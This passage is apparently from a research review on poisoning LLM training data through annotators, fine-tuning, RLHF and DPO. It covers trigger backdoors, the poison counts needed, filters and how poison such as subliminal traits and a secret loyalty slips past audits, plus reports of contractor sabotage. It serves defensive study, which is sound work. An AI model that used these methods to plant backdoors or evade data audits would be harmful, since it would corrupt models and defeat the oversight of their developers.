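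Fine-tuning is closer to annotation, because the model learns from example prompts and answers that people may have written. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every dataset size, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

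They fitted a curve to the Llama results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

On this curve, three or four extra poisoned examples offset a hundredfold increase in the dataset, from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the equation is best treated as a summary of this range. The number of poisoned examples required also depends on training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

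The poisoned models behaved well without the trigger. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. Fine-tuning lowered its score on an easy science test from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so a company comparing the two would have preferred the poisoned model.

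These experiments covered three behaviours that depended on a fixed trigger: gibberish, switching language, and complying with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test false beliefs, harmful actions by AI agents, preference data, or changes that appear without a trigger. The largest model they pretrained is also small by current standards.

The experiments also did not show that a backdoor would survive until release. Further clean training weakened the backdoors, and about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. In earlier work, though, backdoors in larger models survived safety training. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of how much poison it takes to install a simple backdoor, but much weaker evidence of how much it takes to affect a finished product.

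### The first attacks on preference data

Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a trigger, and marks the more harmful answer as the more harmless one. They did this by editing a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers after the trigger.

Changing the language model was much harder. The backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,130. A backdoor limited to one topic took 3%. They suggest that the second stage of RLHF gives some protection because the poisoner no longer chooses or labels the answers. They call RLHF "surprisingly robust" and think poisoning 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

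Other early attacks had different goals. RankPoison, the method in *RLHFPoison* (2023), reverses labels so that the trained model writes longer answers. Best-of-Venom, by Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), adds new poisoned comparisons instead. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the poison fractions in this group of studies at 1–5%. Wu and colleagues reported 0.3% for an attack on reward models, but that was their most extreme case.

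DPO lacks the second stage that seemed to protect RLHF. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough. People usually quote this figure, but it applies only to an attacker who first trains a model on the whole clean dataset and uses it to choose which comparisons to poison. At 0.5%, the poisoned model's answers to prompts with the trigger scored 3.42 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. An attacker who picked comparisons at random needed to poison 4% to reach 3.43.

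Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Poisoning 25% of the comparisons, selected using the trained model, had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. The difference between attacks with and without a trigger fits the minimum that Yang and colleagues derived, because no honest labels counteract a trigger that appears only in poisoned examples.

PoisonBench (Fu et al., 2024) compared many models. It found a log-linear relationship between the poison fraction and the effect, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). Under such a relationship, going from 1% to 2% poisoned data adds as much to the effect as going from 2% to 4%, so the first poisoned examples do the most damage. Some models also responded to variations of the trigger that they had never seen in training.

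### Natural triggers and chosen labels

A strange word in hundreds of prompts is fairly easy to notice. Dutta and colleagues instead used a natural kind of prompt as the trigger, a violent request from someone who sounds angry. Their attacker has an annotator's access and adds angry sentences to some prompts and reverses the labels. They poisoned 1% of the data, or about 425 comparisons if they used all of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. After DPO, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests with angry wording it hadn't seen before, compared with 24% of ordinary prompts. An attack with a fixed, unusual trigger reached only 48% on the unseen wording.

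The attack also worked with the two-stage form of RLHF, reaching 66% on a smaller model at the same 1% poisoning rate. That rate is lower than Rando and Tramèr's 5%, but the two studies used different models and targets and measured success differently, so the gap isn't good evidence that newer systems are easier to poison.

Abbas and colleagues used a dialect as the trigger in fine-tuning, pairing prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers. With 1% of the dataset poisoned (about 40 of 4,000 examples), a small model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic. Its answers to the same prompts in standard English were comparatively unaffected, so testing only in standard English would have missed most of the harm.

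Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied an attacker who can only reverse labels and doesn't use a trigger. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons and scored them on public tests of safety and general chat. These are the results for the smaller of their two models:

| Labels reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% at random | 93.2 | 91.9 |
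| 0.5% chosen to reduce safety | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% chosen to reduce safety | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Random reversals, which resemble carelessness, lowered the chat score and left safety almost unchanged. The chosen reversals did the opposite. A company that checked only general quality would therefore have suspected the randomly reversed dataset instead of the poisoned one. An ordinary safety test could have caught this attack, but it couldn't catch a backdoor with a secret trigger. Shi and colleagues measured only reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that damage to a reward model doesn't always reach the language model.

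In both *SAFER* and the 0.5% result for DPO, the attacker reverses comparisons that a trained model rates as especially clear. This helps the defender. A company that followed Liu and colleagues' advice would choose its gold questions in much the same way, so the most efficient comparisons to reverse are also among the most likely to be gold questions. A second annotator would also probably notice that the reversed labels were wrong.

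### Attacks that failed alone

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed backdoors through more than one stage of training. They first poisoned fine-tuning data that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%), close to the counts that Souly and colleagues found, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. But training on clean preference data afterwards reduced that rate to nearly zero.

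In DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference comparisons gave the attack a 92.8% success rate on the smallest model, and poisoning 2% gave it 100%. In two-stage RLHF, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect.

Poisoning both stages was more effective than poisoning either alone. With 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. It used about 450 poisoned items, compared with about 640 for the DPO attack at 1.5%. In two-stage RLHF, neither part worked alone, but the combination largely succeeded on the larger models, though not on the smallest. Clean preference training had evidently suppressed the first backdoor without removing it. The combined attack needs the same trigger in both datasets, so it suits one poisoner who works on both, or two who cooperate.

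A more recent attack on DPO had limited success even with a large share of the data poisoned. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models express negative views of AI when the subject came up. The paper reports that the models learned to favour the poisoned answers over the alternatives, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote on new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO teaches a model which of two answers is better, and does not directly train it to produce the better one.

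Subtler changes to a model's character may need less data than the 25–50% that Pathmanathan and colleagues used in attacks without a trigger. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) induced several behavioural traits by replacing both answers on about 5% of preference prompts and rewriting about 5% of the fine-tuning answers. It left the data unchanged for sycophancy, because ordinary DPO training produced that trait anyway. A company that finds an unwanted trait in its model therefore can't assume somebody planted it.

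The table lists the main results. Counts marked "about" were converted from the reported fractions. For DPO and RLHF, the conversions assume a dataset of 42,500 comparisons unless the study used another size.

| Study | Stage | Goal | Fraction | Count | What the attacker did besides choosing labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% of tokens (13B model) | 250 (100 failed) | Wrote documents |
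| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch language after a trigger | 0.05–9% | 50–90 | Wrote prompts and answers |
| Abbas and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Toxic answers to a dialect | 1% | About 40 | Wrote prompts and answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then clean DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | Up to 4% of refusals (failed) | Up to 180 | Wrote prompts and answers |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model | Favour harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% | 212 | Wrote prompts |
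| Rando and Tramèr | Full RLHF | Harmful answers after a trigger | 5% | About 2,130 | Wrote prompts |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model, then RLHF | Harmful answers after a trigger | 5% (failed) | About 2,130 | Edited prompts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, chosen pairs | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% | 212 | Edited prompts, saw the whole dataset |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random pairs | Harmful answers after a trigger | 4–5% | About 1,700–2,130 | Edited prompts |
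| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, chosen pairs | Harmful answers, no trigger | 25% | About 10,600 | Saw the whole dataset |
| Dutta and colleagues | DPO | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests | 1% | About 425 | Edited prompts |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | 2% | About 850 | Edited prompts |
| Shi and colleagues | Reward model | Lower safety, no trigger | 0.5% | About 510 | Saw the whole dataset |
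| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO | Negative views of AI | 10% (limited success) | Not given | Used poisoned pairs about AI |
| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | Fine-tuning and DPO | A behavioural trait, no trigger | About 5% at each stage | Not given | Replaced answers |

### How many annotators it would take

A poison fraction of 0.5% sounds tiny, but a poisoner who wants to pass the checks can corrupt only a small part of their own work. Suppose M annotators do equal amounts of work, the attack needs a fraction f of the whole dataset, and each poisoner corrupts a fraction q of their own labels. The attack then needs M × f / q poisoners. With 200 annotators, the numbers are:

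| Fraction the attack needs | Each poisoner corrupts everything | Each corrupts 10% | Each corrupts 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1% | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 2% | 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 5% | 10 | 100 | Impossible |

A backdoor that survives full RLHF requires poisoning 5% of the dataset, so half the workforce would have to corrupt a tenth of their labels. Quality control is therefore a real obstacle to these attacks, because it forces poisoners to spread their bad labels thinly. The obstacle is smaller if work is unevenly shared. Someone who does 5% of the labelling can poison 0.5% of the dataset by corrupting a tenth of their labels.

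If the attack instead needs a fixed number of bad labels, one annotator could supply them without accomplices, and a bigger dataset wouldn't help the company. An annotator who labels 1,000 items a week and corrupts 2% of them supplies 20 bad labels a week. At that rate, reaching 90 would take about a month, 212 would take 11 weeks, 425 would take five months and 2,130 would take two years.

For preference data, it isn't clear whether the number of poisoned comparisons matters or their share. Most of the experiments used one dataset of one size, so they can't separate the two. In a dataset of a million comparisons, 0.5% would be 5,000 labels instead of 212. Rando and Tramèr have one result that favours share. The attack worked less well with two passes through data with 3% poison than with one pass through data with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned examples in total. But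 training on the same example twice may have less effect than training on two different ones. An experiment that held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while increasing the clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for fine-tuning, would be much better evidence.

### Powers that annotators may not have

Every attack with an artificial trigger requires control over prompts, which some annotators have. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers, and Rando and Tramèr note that dividing these jobs between two people could make the process more robust. Pathmanathan and colleagues regard attacks with artificial triggers as less practical because annotators often can't add a trigger.

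A natural trigger doesn't entirely solve this problem for the poisoner. If the company writes the prompts and assigns them at random, honest annotators will label most of the angry, violent requests and teach the model the opposite of what the poisoner wants. Dutta and colleagues' attacker avoids this by adding the angry sentences, so their result doesn't show what an annotator could do with labels alone.

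Assuming that an attacker can see the whole dataset is even less realistic, because annotators see only their own items and could not train a model on everyone else's. They might use a public model to guess which comparisons matter most, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the best comparisons to poison differed between models. Two of their three models shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, and the third shared almost none with either. An annotator who can't identify the best comparisons is closer to the attacker who chose at random, who needed to poison 4–5% of the data in their DPO experiment.

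People who write fine-tuning examples have the most suitable access for poisoning, because they control both the prompt and the answer. They also need the fewest poisoned examples of any group in the table. One person could easily write fifty to ninety examples, but in the attacks on safety each one contains a harmful answer that a reviewer could recognise. Later preference training may also disable the backdoor.

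Nearly all of these researchers poisoned datasets that other people had collected, so their attackers never had to get past a vendor. Rando and Tramèr state that they assume no quality checks. Suppose their 212 poisoned comparisons came from one annotator who corrupted 2% of 10,600 labels, and a second person judged 15% of that annotator's work. If honest people agree 75% of the time, the vendor would expect about 400 disagreements in the 1,590 repeated items, give or take 17. The poison would add at most 32. That might be just enough to raise suspicion, but plenty of honest annotators would look as bad. The vendor would do better to read the disagreements, because about 32 of them would have a harmful answer marked as the harmless one, all with the same trigger in the prompt.

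## Experiments with filters that inspect the data before training

A dataset filter can inspect items that have only one label, where comparing annotators' labels can't expose poison. It can also catch poison from an annotator with a perfect record, as long as the poison looks unusual in some way.

The experiments repeatedly use three kinds of filter. A word-frequency test flags examples containing words that are suspiciously common in the new data compared with a reference set known to be clean. A clustering filter converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags examples that resemble one another more than they resemble the reference set. The third kind is a language model that reads the examples and flags suspicious ones.

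### Detection rates and false alarms

A filter's worth depends on its detection rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter catches 80% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples. It will flag 200 poisoned examples and about 998 clean ones, so only one flag in six is correct. In general:

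odds that a flagged example is poisoned = (poisoned examples / clean examples) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

If the two rates are equal, the filter does no better than deleting examples at random, and the share of poison stays the same.

Deleting all 1,198 flagged examples would remove 1.2% of the company's data, a loss most projects could tolerate. Finding out who made the poison is harder because someone has to read the flagged examples, which takes 20 hours at a minute each.

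The filter also leaves 50 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 to 90 were enough for an attack to succeed in some fine-tuning experiments. A poisoner would have to submit about 450 examples to get 90 past this filter.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model pretrained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. An attacker could still get 250 documents through by publishing about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.0003% of the total. The same filter would be a much better defence against an annotator, who would have to write 90,000 poisoned examples to get 90 through.

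But these figures assume that every poisoned example is equally likely to be caught. A poisoner who knows how the filter works can submit only examples it misses. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping how filters work secret. They also recommend planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them.

A high detection rate can also come with many false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a new filter on 19 poisoned datasets of images and text. The filter caught at least 90% of the poison in each, while three older filters averaged between 7% and 47%. But on one dataset it wrongly flagged 16.2% of the clean data. At that rate, the company in the example would lose about 16,000 clean data points.

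### Three filters against an insider

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested all three kinds of filter in *Insider Training* (2025). Their attacker works inside an AI company and knows its defences. The training is officially meant to shorten a model's answers, but the attacker secretly wants to make the model fond of turkeys or the United Kingdom.

In the fine-tuning attack, a biased model wrote the training answers, and the researchers removed any that openly mentioned the subject. In the other attack, which used reinforcement learning, the grader rewarded answers for praising the subject as well as for being brief, and some prompts invited the model to talk about the subject.

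For comparison, the researchers also removed 10% of the examples at random. The table gives each filter's detection rate, followed by its false-alarm rate where there was one. The fine-tuning datasets have no false-alarm rate because every example in them was poisoned.

| Filter | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK (handmade prompts) | Reinforcement learning, UK (existing prompts) |
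| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model as reviewer | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Clustering by meaning | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The filters did better against attacks on reinforcement learning than against attacks on fine-tuning. Clustering caught 68% of the turkey prompts with very few false alarms. Against the other attacks, no filter caught more than 23% of the poisoned data.

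The filters may have done better against the reinforcement-learning poison because it was easier to spot, rather than because of the type of training. That poison consisted of prompts that led towards one subject, mixed with clean prompts. The fine-tuning poison avoided its subject and had no clean examples to stand out from.

The researchers trained models on the filtered data. Filtering didn't noticeably weaken the fine-tuning attacks. It seemed to weaken most of the reinforcement-learning attacks, but for the two UK attacks, removing data at random worked about as well overall. With the handmade prompts, for example, the model preferred the UK to another country 31% of the time after random removal, 37% after clustering and 14% after review by a language model, compared with about 20% for the original model. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues couldn't rule out that the attacks had failed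 by chance.

These attacks also used far more poisoned data than one annotator could normally supply. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, 25% or 50% of the data was poisoned, and fine-tuning attacks needed about 75% to reach comparable success.

The study's result on clean data matters more for annotation projects. The researchers set each filter to flag 10% of clean, ordinary instructions, then ran it on an unpoisoned dataset of harmful prompts, the kind that companies use to teach models to refuse. Clustering flagged 13.6% of these prompts, and the word-frequency test flagged 77.6%. Both filters flag examples that differ from a reference set, and legitimate safety data differs a lot from ordinary instructions. A company that deleted everything the word-frequency test flagged would have lost most of its safety examples.

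### A secret loyalty in diluted data

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, provide evidence for and against filters. They trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already seemed inclined towards such acts. Otherwise, the models behaved normally.

The dilution test mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chatbot conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how concerning they were as training data, from 1 to 5. Its instructions didn't mention politicians or loyalty.

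| Share of poison | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Test conversations in which the trained model showed the loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 55.5% |

The monitor found poison in every mixture, and Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. Reading the data also worked better than questioning the finished models, an approach in which auditors found nothing unless they knew the politician's name.

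But the share of flags that were correct fell from 71% to 33% as the poison became more dilute, while the attack remained about as effective. The share seems to have fallen because there was less poison to find, not because the monitor got worse. The monitor wrongly flagged two conversations in each mixture, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. It probably caught between 30% and 50% of the poison each time, judging by how many poisoned conversations a sample of 100 would contain on average. These rates are rough because the counts are very small.

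In the dataset with 250 poisoned examples out of 100,000, if the monitor caught 40% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, it would flag 100 poisoned examples and about 2,000 clean ones. It would also have to read far more than 100 conversations, because a random sample of 100 would contain no poison 78% of the time.

The poison in this study was overt, since each poisoned conversation encouraged extreme action. It was also plentiful, since the researchers fixed the number of poisoned conversations used in training, counting repeats, at about 48,000 for every mixture. The result therefore shows that adding clean data doesn't remove the loyalty, but it doesn't show that a few examples could create it. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000 examples in the same training setup.

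### Filters that score quality

Many companies also use automatic filters that score each example's quality and keep only the best. These are probably the closest automated equivalent of quality control for annotators. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such filters also remove poison.

In these experiments, the filters removed many openly harmful examples, which tended to get low scores. But poisoned examples that looked harmless scored about as well as ordinary data. One filter could raise the share of harmful examples because it removed clean examples faster than harmful ones.

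The researchers then designed poison to score well. When the filter discarded 90% of the data, more than 90% of the poison based on harmful examples survived. The trained models' answers to harmful requests averaged between 3.30 and 4.01 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

A filter that keeps so much poison while discarding most other data increases the share of poison. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the filter keeps 1,000, including 90 poisoned ones, the share rises from 1% to 9%. This is a severe test because the researchers used a quality scorer to improve the poison, whereas a malicious annotator may not know which scorer a company uses. Still, a high quality score is poor evidence that an example is safe.

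### Poison in which no single item looks wrong

A careful reader might have recognised much of the poison in the experiments described so far. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that checking examples one at a time has a basic weakness. They built attacks entirely from examples that were harmless on their own but taught a harmful lesson through a pattern across them. The attacks worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and evaded a stronger monitor that had caught other attacks.

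Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested what happens when the defender knows about the attack. They created datasets of short, ordinary answers that made models fond of Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The poison survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. (One of the 11 was random removal, which nobody would expect to work.)

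None of the word-frequency tests or language-model reviewers caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the reviewer had a full description of the attack. A reviewer without that description flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Badly built filters can't explain this failure, because the same filters caught every example of a cruder backdoor. Given a detailed description, a language model also caught every example in reconstructions of two attacks by Davies and colleagues, with no false alarms.

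However, the defences had some effect. The next table shows how often trained models named the attacker's subject when asked for a favourite, such as a religion or country. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Subject | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, paraphrased data | GPT-4.1 mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
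| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| UK | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

On the smaller model, paraphrasing cut the attack's effect by at least half for three of the four subjects, so the paper understates its benefit by calling the reductions marginal. It didn't help with the fourth subject, though, so a company couldn't rely on it. Another defence, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

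The researchers found nothing suspicious in the examples when they read them, but they didn't formally test human reviewers.

### Whether an annotator could produce such data

The poison in *Phantom Transfer* came from language models that the attacker controlled. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's writing even though the writing never mentions it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects. If so, a person's wording might carry similar signals, though the study didn't test human writing. The person would have to produce those signals consistently over thousands of answers, without knowing which choices of wording matter.

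An annotator could use a chatbot to write the answers, as some crowd workers already do against the rules. The amount needed would still be a serious obstacle. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, this attack depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. In a project with 200 annotators who do equal amounts of work, reaching 40% would take 80 people who poisoned everything they wrote. A smaller share might also have some effect, but most of the main datasets were 100% poisoned.

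The result is therefore more worrying for a company that buys or generates a dataset written entirely by a model. A vendor or employee in charge of that model would have the tool to make the poison and control enough of the data for it to work. *Phantom Transfer* is evidence that undetectable poison can exist, but weak evidence that ordinary annotators could make it.

People who only choose between answers have even less opportunity to hide a message. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone can transmit a trait. A neutral model wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model, biased towards an animal, labelled them as preferred or rejected. Training the first model on those labels could shift its preference towards the animal, and reversing the labels could shift it away. The effect varied between animals and was weakest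 for pandas.

The main experiment used the biased model's internal probabilities to make the choices. A person looking at two lists of numbers has no comparable way to tell which one a panda-loving model would favour. The person could let a model choose, but then the model is again the source of the poison.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an experiment more relevant to human contributors. It studied an outsider who contributes a small part of a crowdsourced dataset and wants the trained model to reveal other people's contributions. The poison consisted of ordinary-looking questions and answers on the project's subject. In one model, adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 clean ones let the attacker recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

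The best filter tested had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. Most of the poison went undetected. The attacker used a model to plan the attack, but the examples didn't depend on hidden patterns of wording, so a person could plausibly have written them. The attack aimed to leak data rather than change the model's opinions or safety, but the study still shows that poison can evade filters at a scale one contributor could manage.

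### Looking for patterns across the whole dataset

If no single example looks wrong, a filter can look for what the examples have in common. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, did this with *Phantom Transfer*-style datasets. They took the embedding of each answer, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked for the 20 words or phrases closest to that average.

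If they knew which model had written the data, the list included a term related to the hidden subject 97% of the time, and a term related to a given wrong subject 7% of the time. If they didn't know, the rates were 57% and 11%, because each model also has its own style. The method often identified only the general area, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism.

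All the datasets in this test were entirely poisoned. A simple calculation shows why a small share of poison would be harder to find. Suppose each poisoned answer shifts the embedding by δ in some direction, and ordinary variation between answers is σ. With k poisoned answers among n, the average shifts by kδ/n, while random variation in the average is σ/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the signal:

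signal = (k / √n) × (δ / σ)

When 250 of 100,000 answers are poisoned, k/√n is 0.79. If one annotator wrote all 250 and the company averages only that person's 1,000 answers, k/√n rises to 7.9. The company can therefore make the signal ten times stronger by recording who wrote each answer and checking each annotator separately, but honest annotators with distinctive styles would stand out too.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instead search for a hidden instruction that would explain the data. They consider answers y to prompts x, written by a model with a secret instruction, and measure how poorly a candidate instruction s explains them:

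L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

Here p is the probability that the model gives answer y when it has instruction s. With enough unfiltered data, the true instruction gives the lowest possible value of L. The method can't search every instruction, so it finds an approximate solution in numerical form and asks the model to put it into words.

The method recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences generated by models told to love an animal. Seven of the eight established methods the researchers compared it with never identified the animal. The method also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and harmful behaviour from real preference data that the researchers had selected to teach those traits. These results are encouraging because the company can run the search before training without knowing what it is looking for. But the hidden trait had shaped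 the whole of each dataset in these tests, and a few bad labels from one annotator would not do that.

A clean result from one of these methods could also be misleading. Madl (2026) found in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that whether an audit works depends on how the data carry a trait. In one experiment, a model acquired about 63% of another model's sycophancy from data that passed four different audits.

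## Reports from working annotation projects

Unlike in a poisoning experiment, nobody has a list of the poisoned examples in a commercial annotation project. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from journalists, leaked documents and contractors, including one contractor who has admitted to sabotage.

### A contractor who picked the worst answers

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had helped train models for various AI companies. The contractor sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. According to Slashdot's digest of the article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), the contractor doubted that one rater among hundreds makes much difference,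 but added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

This is one anonymous person's word, but the behaviour is specific enough to compare with the checks. Suppose the contractor chose at random half the time and tried to pick the worse answer the other half, succeeding in 95% of those attempts. They would get 27.5% of two-choice gold questions right. Their chance of passing the earlier test by getting at least 16 of 20 questions right would be less than one in 500,000.

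Agreement scores would also expose this contractor. If two honest annotators agree on 75% of comparisons, the contractor would agree with an honest colleague on about 37.5%, and a dozen repeated items would usually be enough to show the difference. A check on working speed might catch the random choices, but probably not the deliberate ones, because the contractor has to read every answer to find the worst.

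Ordinary quality control should stop someone who works this way. If the contractor lasted on several projects, those projects may have had few gold questions, or perhaps nobody acted on the results. The contractor may also have answered honestly more often than the quotation suggests. Someone who reverses only a tenth of their answers would usually pass.

The contractor's doubt about their own influence is reasonable. If one of 500 equally productive raters reverses every label, the average honest signal falls by only 0.4%. A saboteur who reversed labels on only one subject could pass every check described here, but random assignment would still limit them to about one in 500 of that subject's labels.

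### Dismissals for using AI

Cox wrote mainly about people who lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. Such projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

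Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the passage that Slashdot quotes.

The internal instructions for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, forbid AI detection tools as unreliable. This fits the high false-alarm rates that Zhang, Katoh and Pei found when language models were used to detect AI-written survey answers. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The instructions tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to tell evaluators why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

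That secrecy is unusual for quality control. Annotators who make honest mistakes improve faster if a reviewer explains them, so withholding the reason makes sense only if some annotators would use it to get past the checks. The survey experiments support the policy, because the one AI agent that passed the tests was built by someone who knew what they were. But the policy can harm honest people whose style resembles a chatbot's, because they can't answer a suspicion that nobody has explained to them.

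The secrecy may also be incomplete. Contractors often post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. Anyone who reads enough of these discussions can learn what looks suspicious.

A poisoner who writes their own answers at a normal pace would show none of the listed signs. The ban on AI has some security value, because pasted text could carry hidden traits, as in *Phantom Transfer*. But the dismissed contractor described wanting "a little boost", and nothing in the article suggests that anyone who used AI was trying to influence OpenAI's models.

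### Spam and open documents at Scale AI

Scale AI, a large annotation company, had problems with both quality and integrity. In 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported on "Bulba Experts", a programme through which Scale supplied training data to Google. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe large amounts of spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

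Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid because there weren't enough people to track them down. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Some spammers Scale had removed got back in by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a type of detection tool that reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use.

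A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the report contained many inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before delivering anything to customers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the contractors, who were describing what people submitted and got paid for. A vendor can pay for bad work and still delete it before delivery. The accounts that Landymore summarises don't establish how much spam reached Google, and they don't include any claim that spammers were trying to change its models.

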